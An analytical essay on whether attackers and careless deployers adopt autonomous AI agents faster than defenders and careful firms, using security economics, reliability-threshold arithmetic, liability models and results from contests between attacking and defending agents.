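# Why careless actors may deploy autonomous agents faster than responsible ones

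## The claim and what would test it

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It plans a task, runs software tools, reads the results and adjusts its next step. The person or firm that deploys an agent benefits from its work but does not always bear the harm when it goes wrong. The claim is therefore that people who do not bear the harm their agents cause will hand work to those agents sooner, and with less supervision, than people who do. For example, a thief loses little if his agent crashes a hospital's computers, but the hospital's own security staff would have to answer for a crash caused by their agent, so they test it, ask permission and wait before using it.

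The claim combines two comparisons. One compares attackers, who use computers to steal, extort, spy or disrupt, with defenders, the organisations and security staff who protect their own or their clients' systems. The other compares careless users, lawful people or firms that deploy an agent without the precautions its possible harm would justify, with careful ones. The two comparisons need separate treatment because attackers and defenders differ in much besides who pays for the damage. An unreliable tool is good enough for breaking into one machine out of ten thousand but not for keeping all ten thousand running, and that would be true even if attackers paid for all the damage. Two accountants who let an agent pay invoices, one with checks and one without, are doing the same job, so a difference between them is better evidence about incentives. Unfortunately, most of the published argument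 concerns attackers and defenders.

### How much an agent may do

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) sorts agents into four levels by how much they may do without a person's approval. The handling of a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password, can illustrate the levels. At Level 0, the agent flags the email and a person decides what to do. At Level 1, the agent assists an analyst who wants to know who else received the email by writing a search for the analyst to run. At Level 2, the agent does parts of the job alone but stops for approval at critical points, so it deletes every copy of the email but asks before locking the account of the employee who clicked. At Level 3, it also locks the account and wipes the laptop without asking, and the security team reads about it afterwards. The term "autonomous agent" fits Level 3 and much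 of Level 2, where an agent carries out a multi-step task with little or no human approval of each step.

The levels describe an agent's authority, not its ability, so the same model can run at Level 1 in one office and Level 3 in another. The deployer chooses the level, and incentives influence that choice. Shahriar and colleagues found that agents for attack are more autonomous than agents for defence, which often have to wait for a human's approval. This gives the claim limited support, because the survey covers research systems. Many of the attacking ones are tools for penetration testing, in which security specialists break into a system to find its flaws, and the people who build these tools are not the careless actors the claim describes. The finding suggests that attack as a task tolerates autonomy, but it doesn't show what criminals do.

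### Three meanings of "faster"

An actor can be faster by using agents earlier, using them more widely, or giving them more autonomy in each deployment. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) analyzes fraud discussions on Dread, a dark-web forum. Posts about fraud tools and techniques already contained some AI vocabulary before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. AI vocabulary first appeared in posts about carrying out a fraud 18 months after the release, and in posts about getting the money out 27 months after it. These two stages account for only 8 of more than 1,000 AI-related events in the data. Fraudsters may use tools without discussing them, but the pattern fits early interest in AI with little spread into the crime itself.

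Attackers can evidently adopt AI early without giving it full autonomy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the effort of an intrusion, with humans stepping in only at critical decisions, which is Level 2. According to the same report, as of February 2026 no AI system was known to have carried out a real attack from end to end.

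### Where the claim comes from

The incentive half of the claim is older than modern AI. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argued that trouble follows when the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. When a customer in the United States disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks there grew careless until they were hit by epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. These were all lawful businesses doing the same job under different rules about who pays, so the case bears on careless users more than on criminals. Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian's point that people who would happily spend $100 to protect their own computer would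 not spend $1 to stop it being used against someone else's. Both examples concern how much care people take with a technology they already have, so neither shows anyone adopting a new one sooner.

Anderson gave a reason, too, why an attacker can live with a poor tool. Suppose a product has a million bugs, and each takes on average a billion hours of testing to surface. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year expects to find one (1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000). A defender with ten million hours finds 10,000, yet has only a 1 per cent chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson prints 100,000 and 10 per cent, a slip that flatters the defender.)

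The half of the claim about speed owes more to the security writer Bruce Schneier. *How Changing Technology Affects Security* (2012) compares a bank robber who starts using a car with a police department that must agree it needs one, find the budget, choose a model, buy it and train its officers. *Our Security Models Will Never Work* (2013) adds that attackers are free of the bureaucracy, laws and ethics that slow institutions down. Schneier's examples don't all favor attackers, though. Fingerprinting helped only the police, and radio helped them more than it helped criminals. New criminals moved onto the internet quickly, while the Mafia did not. This suggests that small newcomers adopt technology quickly whether or not they are criminals.

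By 2025 researchers had applied these arguments to AI. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues most directly that attackers can use immature technology because they can easily rerun a failed attack, while a defender's false alarm disrupts normal work and a single missed threat can undo the whole defence. It also predicts that the balance will move towards defenders in the long run, partly because they may get early access to new models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues more narrowly that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools without standard methods for checking their quality, a difficulty attackers don't have.

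Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected the arguments on both sides from earlier literature, nine for each.

| Attackers' advantages in Lohn's list | Defenders' advantages in Lohn's list |
|---|---|
| One success is enough | They shape the digital terrain |
| They choose whom to strike | They can build in resilience |
| They choose when to strike | They can watch their own networks |
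| They choose their goals | They can install computing power on site |
| Targets are easy to find | Attackers must get past every layer |
| Defence requires reliability | They outnumber attackers |
| Defence has more bureaucracy | Attacks take time |
| Defenders repeat one weakness in many systems | Attacks risk escalation |
| Defenders depend on shared parts whose failure spreads | Attacking is illegitimate |

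Most of these entries concern who wins a contest, not who adopts a new tool first. Reliability and bureaucracy directly affect adoption. Defenders have to keep systems running, and Lohn cites the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that grounded airlines in 2024. Defenders may also need approval from users or managers to stop a process, wipe a device or change a spam filter's threshold, and their purchasing and hiring can be slow. But organisations can delegate such decisions in advance, and state hackers, especially those of Western democracies, also need approvals. Attackers face risks too, since a failed attack can reveal their methods and infrastructure. Lohn expects that some attackers who fear retaliation will hesitate to trust agents that misjudge how people react. Lohn does not try to weigh the eighteen arguments against each other, so the list alone cannot settle the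 claim.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports an experiment that tests the reliability requirement. Researchers ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents, using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, for attack and defence. Each team had fifteen minutes to break into the other's machine and repair its own. Defending agents patched a flaw in 54.3 per cent of cases, while attacking agents gained a first foothold in 28.3 per cent. When success also required keeping the defended machine fully available, the defenders' rate fell to 23.9 per cent. The sample was too small to distinguish this from the attackers' rate. The availability requirement therefore removed the defenders' lead but did not put the attackers ahead. A longer match might have helped the attackers, since a full break-in takes several steps.

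There is a reasonable argument that attackers will hold back, because real attacks need stealth and discipline, and an agent that behaves unpredictably can reveal the attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes this argument and replies that cheap automation spreads even when it works badly, as phishing kits did. The reply is historically plausible, but it relies on falling costs, which also give defenders a reason to deploy agents. To show that attackers will deploy them faster than defenders, it needs a further premise about who bears the consequences of errors.

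### The adoption condition

A simple inequality supplies that premise. An actor deploys an agent when its own gain exceeds the part of the expected harm that falls on it, plus the cost of precautions and approval:

G > s × H + C

G is the actor's gain over its next best option. H is the expected harm to everyone, calculated by multiplying the probability of each kind of harm by its size and adding the results. The share of that harm the actor bears is s, and C is the cost of precautions and approval.

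Some invented figures show how a gap arises. Each year, an agent would save its deployer $100,000, cause $300,000 in expected harm, and require $20,000 in precautions and approval. A deployer who bears all the harm faces a cost of $320,000 and declines. One who bears a tenth of it faces $50,000 and goes ahead. If the agent improves so that expected harm falls by $50,000 each year, the first deployer will also go ahead once the harm drops below $80,000, which takes nearly four and a half years. Throughout that gap, the second deployer is running an agent whose total cost, including harm to others, exceeds its savings.

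The same arithmetic shows where the claim should fail. If an agent only drafts memos, H is small and everyone adopts at about the same time. If the exposed deployer stood to gain $400,000 instead of $100,000, it would go ahead at once despite bearing all the harm. For attackers, s is not zero, because they risk arrest and the loss of their tools. It is small for a judgment-proof actor, one too poor to pay in full for the harm it causes. Skipping precautions lowers C and raises H, which benefits only an actor with a small s.

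The condition also applies to each autonomy level separately. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 saves the time spent on approvals but adds the harm those approvals would have prevented. For a given task, this trade-off sets a reliability threshold, the lowest share of correct actions at which the actor benefits from letting the agent act. Defenders may face burdens that attackers do not. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) presents a speculative scenario in which organisations use agents to patch other companies' software without waiting for the vendor, and notes that this raises questions about whether the patch is correct and who is liable.

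### What would count as evidence

The claim would have strong support if, among actors who do the same task with access to the same models, those who bear less of the harm deployed agents earlier or at a higher autonomy level. Even stronger evidence would be a change in how people use agents after a change in who pays for the harm, such as a new liability rule. The claim would be weaker if attackers with good access to agents kept using older tools, if defenders regularly deployed agents first, or if careful and careless firms supervised their agents in much the same way.

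There is already some evidence that attackers keep to older tools. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found little disruption from generative AI. Low-skilled criminals got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of generative AI. Adoption was mostly in areas that criminals had already automated, such as social media bots and the manipulation of search rankings. In the condition's terms, G was small, so even a criminal who bears none of the harm has no reason to replace a script that works. The study leaves out state hackers and organised crime groups, for whom the gain could be larger.

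Defenders have also gone first at least once. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access, for defensive work, to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that these firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to technology firms in China and Russia, which could not get the model. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 per cent. The number exploited did not change, which suggests the share fell because more flaws were disclosed.

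This is evidence against the claim that attackers start using agents first, but only for one model and one task. Anthropic chose who got access first, so the case shows what a supplier can do about access and is only weak evidence of what would have happened if incentives had decided the order. The comparison firms also work under different disclosure rules, and Mosk could see when vendors fixed a flaw but not when users installed the fix.

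### Why attackers' adoption is hard to measure

Outsiders learn which software attackers use only when an AI developer catches an account misusing its service, when investigators find traces in a victim's systems, or when someone talks on a forum. If an attacker runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on private hardware, the developer cannot see the misuse. Even when an attack is detected, investigators can rarely tell how much AI contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a rise in recorded attacks may reflect AI, better detection or something unrelated.

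All of this would lead to undercounting, but commercial interest encourages overcounting, because many of the firms that report on attackers' use of AI sell protection against it. Hughes and colleagues note that such firms have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. For example, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, attributed 80.83 per cent of recorded ransomware events (in which malware locks a victim's files until the victim pays) to attackers who use AI. Two of its four authors worked for the security company Safe Security. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper named almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence, and described Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years, as AI-driven. MIT's business school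 withdrew the paper. Siegel replied that its main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. The need for such a measure is hard to dispute.

Honest mistakes happen too. Security analysts mistook a university prototype of AI-powered ransomware, which would not work outside the laboratory, for real malware, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*. Experts can also disagree about how to classify an incident that nobody doubts happened. Adkins and colleagues write that an attacker in August 2025 automated the entire attack process with Claude, Anthropic's model, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published six months later, recognised no end-to-end attack by an AI system.

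A confirmed case shows that attackers had started using agents for some purpose by a given date, but it is much weaker evidence of how many others were doing the same. The level of autonomy is even harder to establish, because usually only the attacker or the company hosting the model can read the logs that show who approved each step.

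## How the cost of a mistake decides when an agent is good enough

Suppose each action an agent takes is either right or wrong. A right action gains the deployer G, and a wrong one costs the deployer L. (In the adoption condition G was the gain from a whole deployment. Here it is the gain from one action.) If p is the share of actions that are right, the average result of letting the agent act is

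p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p exceeds the reliability threshold, L ÷ (G + L), which depends only on the ratio of L to G. If a mistake costs nine times what a success earns, the agent has to be right nine times out of ten to break even.

In an invented example, an attacker's agent tries to break into company computers. A success is worth $5,000 and a failure costs $5 of computing, so the agent's threshold, the success rate it needs to break even, is 5 ÷ 5,005, or about 0.1 per cent. An agent that fails 998 times in 1,000 still makes money. A defender's agent disconnects machines it suspects are infected. Disconnecting an infected machine saves $20,000 compared with waiting for an analyst, but disconnecting a healthy one halts orders and costs $200,000. The defender's threshold is therefore 200,000 ÷ 220,000, or about 91 per cent. As agents improve, they pass the attacker's threshold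 long before the defender's, and in the meantime only the attacker gains by deploying them.

Most of that gap comes from the difference between the tasks and would remain even if the attacker paid for accidents. If failed break-ins crashed machines and did an average of $1,000 of accidental damage each, and the attacker had to pay for it, L would rise to $1,005 and the threshold to 17 per cent, still far below 91. When a careless firm and a responsible one use an agent for the same task, the whole difference between their thresholds can come from who pays for the damage. Suppose an agent that pays invoices saves $20 of a clerk's time with each correct payment and does $1,000 of damage with each wrong one. A firm that bears all the damage needs an agent that is right 98 per cent of the time, while one that can leave nine tenths of the damage with its suppliers needs only 83 per cent.

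Doctors have had a formula for about fifty years for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, argue that few use it because it requires a number for every harm. They suggest starting from the probability and asking what ratio of harms would justify acting. In one example, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6 per cent chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. A security team could use the same method. If its agent is right 95 per cent of the time, the team should let it act if a wrong disconnection does less than 19 times the harm that a right one prevents. The team may be able to judge that ratio even if it can't put a price on an outage.

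The p in the formula is also easy to overestimate. Suppose 10 of a firm's 10,000 machines are infected, and the agent catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the healthy ones. It will disconnect about 110 machines, only 10 of them infected, so about 9 per cent of its actions are right. To reach 91 per cent, it could wrongly flag only one of the 9,990 healthy machines.

### Many tries and many actions

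Repetition usually helps an attacker, who needs only one success, and hurts a defender, who has to avoid every error. An attacking agent that succeeds in 3 per cent of its tries has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 tries (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), but a defending agent that gets 99 per cent of its actions right has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 actions without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰).

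Researchers who test agents similarly distinguish between succeeding at least once in several runs of a task and succeeding every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and found that agents that solved a task often failed to solve it again. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only slightly. The tasks were customer service and general office work, so the results are weak evidence of how reliable agents are at security.

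Their measure of consistency shows why two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in value. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that solves every task half the time scores 0, while one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 1, though both are 50 per cent accurate. With five tries at each task, an attacker would complete about 97 per cent of the tasks with the inconsistent agent but only 50 per cent with the consistent one. A defender would prefer the consistent agent, because staff can learn which tasks it can do, hand those over and keep the rest.

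The figures for 100 tries and 100 actions both need qualifying. The attacker's 95 per cent is right only if each try has an independent 3 per cent chance of working. If instead three machines in a hundred have a flaw the agent can exploit, an attacker who tries 100 different machines will probably get into one, but trying a machine without the flaw 100 times will achieve nothing. Repetition therefore helps a thief who will rob anyone more than a spy who wants one ministry's files.

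The firm in the example above should deploy the agent even though the chance of 100 disconnections without a mistake is only 37 per cent, unless a single mistake could ruin the firm. Ninety-nine right disconnections save $1.98 million and one wrong one costs $200,000, so the firm comes out $1.78 million ahead. If one in every hundred wrong disconnections stops a factory at a cost of $50 million, the average L rises to about $700,000 and the threshold to 97 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason: an agent can have a good average score if it behaves well 99 per cent of the time, even if it causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent.

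### How the gap can close

The $20,000 that the defender gains from a correct disconnection is the cost of waiting for a person. If attackers start using agents and can reach the payroll system in twenty minutes instead of two days, waiting might cost $200,000. The threshold then falls to 200,000 ÷ 400,000, or 50 per cent, because waiting has become more expensive, even though the defender's agent hasn't improved. Attackers' use of agents can therefore lead defenders to adopt them sooner.

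There is some evidence that waiting is becoming riskier. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites an analysis of 3,549 software flaws matched with exploits, the programs or techniques that take advantage of them. The median gap between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 days in 2021 and about five in 2023. In 2025 there was no gap. The data exclude flaws that nobody exploited, and they may exaggerate the fall if they also miss recent flaws whose exploits have yet to appear. Most of the fall also came before agents were much use for this work, and Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops security agents. Still, even a much smaller fall would make it risky to leave urgent decisions until after the weekend.

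Defenders can also lower L. If staff can reconnect a healthy machine within minutes, a wrong disconnection might cost $5,000 instead of $200,000, and the threshold drops to 20 per cent even if attacks are no faster.

| Invented case | Gain from a right action | Loss from a wrong one | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, break-in | $5,000 | $5 | 0.1% |
| Defender, disconnection | $20,000 | $200,000 | 91% |
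| Defender, faster attacks | $200,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| Defender, quick reconnection | $20,000 | $5,000 | 20% |
| Defender, faster attacks and quick reconnection | $200,000 | $5,000 | 2.4% |

*Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, an undated post on a personal blog, recommends letting the model propose any action but putting firm rules around what it can carry out, including a limit on how many machines one decision can affect and a way to undo each action. Defenders are well placed to do this because they control the machines, the logs and the permissions. But somebody has to notice a mistake before it can be undone, and some mistakes are permanent. If the agent judges an intruder harmless and the intruder copies customer records, nobody can get those copies back. The safeguards also cost money, so a firm that bears little of L has little reason to buy them.

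The post also describes a double standard that raises L. A team holds a review when an analyst isolates the wrong machine, but tends to switch an agent off for the same mistake. If that is right, the firm loses all the useful work the agent would have done afterwards, so the agent needs a better record than the person it replaces.

Another way to close the gap is to use an agent whose confidence helps predict when it will be wrong. Suppose it is right 80 per cent of the time overall, but 95 per cent of the time in the half of cases where it is most confident. A defender with a 91 per cent threshold can let it act on that half and send the rest to a person. This works only if the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better than before, but that this separation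 improved on the customer service tasks and not on the general ones.

### Scalability against reliability

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* argues more broadly that attackers want scalability, while defenders want reliability. An attack that fails on one system may work on the next, so attackers benefit from anything that reduces the labour per target, even if more attempts fail. The paper's example is Mirai, malware that took over huge numbers of internet-connected devices. A defender who uses a model to detect malware can't see why it flagged a particular program or predict when it will be wrong, so someone has to check its decisions, which takes up much of the labour the model was supposed to save.

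The number of actions an agent takes affects how reliable it must be only when its mistakes happen together. Otherwise, more actions multiply the gains and losses equally. An attacker whose agent fails at ten thousand break-ins suffers many small losses. But if a defender's agent mistakes a routine software update for malware, it may disconnect every updated machine on the same morning, and losing every server at once is far worse than losing each on a different day. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 also took down many machines at once, though no AI agent caused it.

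The paper also points to slow repairs. Before installing a fix, an organisation has to test it and resolve conflicts with other software. Hospitals take an average of 471 days, and some old systems never get the fix. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published fix, work out what flaw it repairs and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Slow repairs also reduce what a defender gains from an agent, because finding a flaw in an hour helps little if the repair takes more than a year. To get the full benefit, the defender would also have to automate testing and installation, and a mistake during installation can break a working system.

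The paper also describes advantages for defenders. Large organisations have more computing power and expertise than most attackers. They can build several layers of defence, or write software in ways that rule out whole classes of flaw, so that one missed threat does less damage. The paper expects these advantages to take time to have their full effect. Its prediction that attackers will benefit first depends largely on the premise that they can rerun a failed attack "with minimal consequences", which it asserts without measuring.

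### Whether failure is cheap for attackers

The $5 for computing in the attacker's example is realistic. *Cybersecurity AI* reports a contest between AI agents in which model use cost about $4.50 per team per match, covering both an attacking and a defending agent. But a failure can also lead to losses beyond the computing bill.

A failed attack can reveal the tools used in it. Suppose that in one failure in four, the defender notices the attempt, works out how it was done and blocks the method everywhere, making a $20,000 tool useless. The average failure then costs $5,005, and the attacker's threshold rises from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent, the same as that of the defender facing faster attacks. A spy agency that spent months finding a secret flaw therefore has a strong reason not to let an unreliable agent use it, while a criminal using free, widely known tools doesn't have this concern.

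A mistake can also lead to arrest. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the threat of punishment deters more attacks than profit calculations alone would predict. Investigators often identify attackers by human traces, such as how they write exploits, which malware they reuse and where they work. An agent that writes new tools for each attack might leave fewer of these traces, but it might also make the attack easier to notice if it behaves clumsily.

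The best-developed argument that attackers care about errors predates today's agents. Defenders have long suffered from false positives, which are alarms about something harmless. In 2010, one in McAfee's antivirus software put millions of PCs into an endless cycle of restarts. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, pointed out that attackers also have false positives, the people they spend effort on who never pay. If each attempt costs C and each real victim yields a net gain of G, attacking everyone is profitable only when the share of real victims exceeds C ÷ (G + C). This is the same formula as the reliability threshold, with the share of real victims in place of the share of right actions. If 1 per cent of people are real victims, a success has to net more than 99 times what an attempt costs.

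Herley used this to explain why so many scammers mention Nigeria even though emails promising a share of a stolen African fortune are notorious. In one online collection of these emails, 51 per cent mentioned it. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence that takes the scammer's time. A believable email would attract many people who later become suspicious and never send money, so the scammer does better with an absurd one that puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible.

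When attempts are expensive and victims are rare, attackers have to leave most potential victims alone. In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker is fairly good at telling likely victims from unlikely ones. The most profitable strategy catches about 8 per cent of the population when one person in ten is a real victim, but only 0.34 per cent when one in a hundred is, so a 10-fold drop in real victims leads to a 24-fold drop in the number caught. Herley suggests that defenders could exploit this by planting fake targets that waste attackers' effort.

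An attacker with little money can't rely on average results, because the money may run out first. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average and each attempt costs $20, an attacker with $10,000 has about a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before the first success. The attacker also has no good way of telling whether the failures are due to bad luck or a flawed plan. An agent that cut the cost to $5 per attempt would let the same budget cover 2,000 attempts and reduce the chance of running out before a success to about 14 per cent.

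Herley's model therefore suggests that effort wasted on errors restrains attackers, and it gives reason to expect agents to loosen that restraint. Murphy and Stone argue that skilled labour has been the main limit on attacks, and that many poorly protected firms have escaped because nobody had the time to attack them. If an agent can conduct the scammer's correspondence, false positives take up little of the scammer's time, and an absurd email is no longer needed to keep them away. A shift towards more believable first emails would be a sign of this.

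However, the explanation of the Nigerian emails is unproven. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Most of the notorious emails might come from beginners who copy a familiar format and earn very little, while a few scammers with better stories make most of the money. Herley also assumes that the risk of arrest is negligible, which is hard to reconcile with Murphy and Stone's account. The objection to the Nigerian example does not change the arithmetic of false positives.

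An attacker who loses little from a failed attempt still need not give an agent much autonomy. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* describes attackers asking a model for twenty versions of a deceptive message, discarding nineteen and editing the best one. This is an effective way to use an unreliable model, but it is Level 0 or 1 because a person makes the choice. Attackers who can tolerate errors have a reason to use AI early, but they have a reason to use full autonomy only when the person's time costs more than the mistakes that person would catch. This is more likely in an attack on ten thousand small targets than in an attack on one large target.

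### What happened when agents fought each other

*Cybersecurity AI* reports a contest in which defending agents lost their lead over attacking agents once they also had to keep their services running. The 23 matches gave 46 team performances. Defending agents patched at least one flaw in 25 of these, and attacking agents gained a first foothold in 13 (28 per cent). Defenders patched a flaw without losing any availability in 11, and in only 7 of those did they also keep the attacker out. The difference between this 7 and the attackers' 13 was not significant.

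The defenders often damaged their own machines. They changed settings that had nothing wrong with them, such as those for remote login, and lost points when services stopped working. Twelve matches were draws. Of the 11 with a winner, only three were decided by an attacker capturing a flag, a hidden piece of text that proves a break-in. Scores for keeping services running decided the other eight.

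The researchers present the result as a challenge to the idea that AI favors attackers. It is fair evidence against the claim that attacking is easier for agents, but weak evidence against the claim that attackers will deploy them sooner. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 11 (44 per cent) kept everything running. If a patch that leaves services running counts as a right action, 44 per cent is far below the defender's 91 per cent threshold and slightly below 50. The attackers' 28 per cent is hundreds of times the 0.1 per cent they need. With those invented costs, the attacker should deploy this agent and the defender should wait, even though it performs about equally well in both roles.

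The contest also did not show that attackers and defenders are equal. With so few matches, the data fit anything from a 14-percentage-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers when services had to stay up. Patching one flaw and gaining one foothold also have no common scale of difficulty. The defenders started with the administrator's password, while the attackers started with only an address. People had to redirect the agents at times, so the contest did not test full autonomy. All the machines ran Linux, and the only model tested, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, so newer models may do better at both attack and defense.

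Fifteen minutes is too short for much of what happens in a real intrusion. Only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine, and several attacks may have run out of time. Real attackers can come back next week, wait for an employee to make a mistake or move on to an easier target. Defenders can also spend months preparing, and they have records of what normal activity looks like.

Even with more time, these contests would not measure the cost of mistakes. A defender that broke a service lost points rather than customers, and an attacker that failed lost nothing. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), which reports on an agent's performance in a contest about industrial control systems, notes that missing an attack or blaming the wrong culprit in such competitions has no real consequences. *AgentLSD* (2026) adds that the challenges are puzzles designed to have a solution, unlike the systems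 that companies run. The contests can help estimate p, but estimating G and L requires other evidence.

Defenders have done better in longer contests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacking agent on simulated company and military networks, first unopposed and then against defending agents. In one-hour sessions on networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when unopposed and none against the most effective defence. In a military scenario with no time limit, it took all 16 machines when unopposed and none when defenders were present. On a simulated company network, the defence cut the number of machines lost by 45 per cent and slowed the attacker by a factor of three.

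These results weaken the suggestion that more time would favor the attacker. But the experiments measured success by the flags or machines the attacker captured, not by whether ordinary users could still work, and in the earlier contest the defenders' lead disappeared when users' ability to work counted. One of the defensive set-ups also gave a single agent administrator access to every machine, which few companies would grant without a lot of testing. On the company network, a smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times sooner than the larger one. But the smaller model then failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defense.

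Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software in both contests. A more direct test of the threshold would let each team decide how much its agent may do without approval, then penalize defenders for outages and attackers for every tool they expose.

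## Why actors who cannot pay take less care

If someone with $30,000 causes $100,000 of damage, the victim can collect at most $30,000, whatever a court orders. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that being judgment-proof, or unable to pay in full for the harm one causes, weakens the motive to take care and makes risky activities more attractive. The claim that careless actors may deploy agents faster involves both effects. Testing, monitoring and supervising an agent are forms of care, while deploying it sooner or for more work increases the amount of risky activity.

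### The model

Call the amount a deployer spends on care x, the probability of an accident p(x), the harm an accident does h, and the deployer's assets y. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The efficient level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

Under strict liability, a deployer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If it has enough assets, it faces this whole sum and chooses the efficient level. If its assets are smaller than the harm, it can lose only y, so it minimises a smaller sum:

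x + p(x) × y

At the efficient level of care, the last dollar spent prevents a dollar of expected harm. If the deployer's assets are a tenth of the harm, that dollar saves the deployer only 10 cents, so it stops spending well before reaching that level. The share of the harm it bears, s in the adoption condition, is its assets divided by the harm (y ÷ h).

Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 million accident, and every $6,900 spent on care halves that chance. The efficient amount to spend is then about $16,100, which cuts the chance to 1 per cent.

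| Deployer's assets | Care under strict liability | Resulting chance of an accident | Care under a negligence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | 5% | $0 |
| $300,000 | $4,100 | 3.3% | $4,100 |
| $400,000 | $6,900 | 2.5% | $16,100 |
| $500,000 | $9,200 | 2% | $16,100 |
| $1,000,000 | $16,100 | 1% | $16,100 |

A deployer with less than $200,000 spends nothing on care, because even the first dollar of care saves it less than a dollar. Above that, care under strict liability rises with the deployer's assets, but reaches the efficient level only when the deployer can pay for the whole accident. Shavell proved that, in general, care is zero at low assets and then rises steadily.

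Under a negligence rule, the deployer pays only if it took less than due care, which Shavell assumes is the efficient level. Taking due care therefore removes the liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. This gives deployers a stronger incentive to take due care, enough for some who couldn't pay for all the harm. In the example, a deployer switches to full care once it has about $368,000, a little more than a third of the harm.

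The negligence rule can lose its advantage, though. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that a careless defendant may escape payment by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. In the example, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of an accident even with efficient care. If a careless deployer does not have to pay for accidents that due care would not have prevented, it saves less by switching to due care, and the last column of the table becomes the same as the second. This defence might often work in cases involving agents, because a firm that skipped testing could argue that no ordinary test would have caught the error.

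### Whether to deploy at all

Now suppose the agent earns its deployer $35,000 a year, and care comes as a single package that cuts the chance of a $1 million accident from 5 to 1 per cent. The table shows the expected yearly profit under strict liability for two firms, one that could pay for the accident and one that has only $100,000.

| Cost of care | Deployer | Profit with care | Profit without care | Decision |
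|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Able to pay | $5,000 | −$15,000 | Deploys with care |
| $20,000 | Has $100,000 | $14,000 | $30,000 | Deploys without care |
| $30,000 | Able to pay | −$5,000 | −$15,000 | Stays out |
| $30,000 | Has $100,000 | $4,000 | $30,000 | Deploys without care |

When care costs $20,000, both firms deploy the agent, but only the richer one takes care. When care costs $30,000, only the poorer firm deploys it. The poorer firm earns $30,000 in both cases because its expected liability without care is only $5,000 (5 per cent of $100,000). The expected harm is $50,000, which is more than the good the agent does, and other people bear $45,000 of that harm.

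With the same figures, the poorer firm can deploy sooner. If the package costs $40,000 at first and gets $5,000 cheaper each year, the firm that can pay breaks even after three years. The poorer firm deploys the agent immediately and runs it without care for more than seven years, until the package costs less than $4,000.

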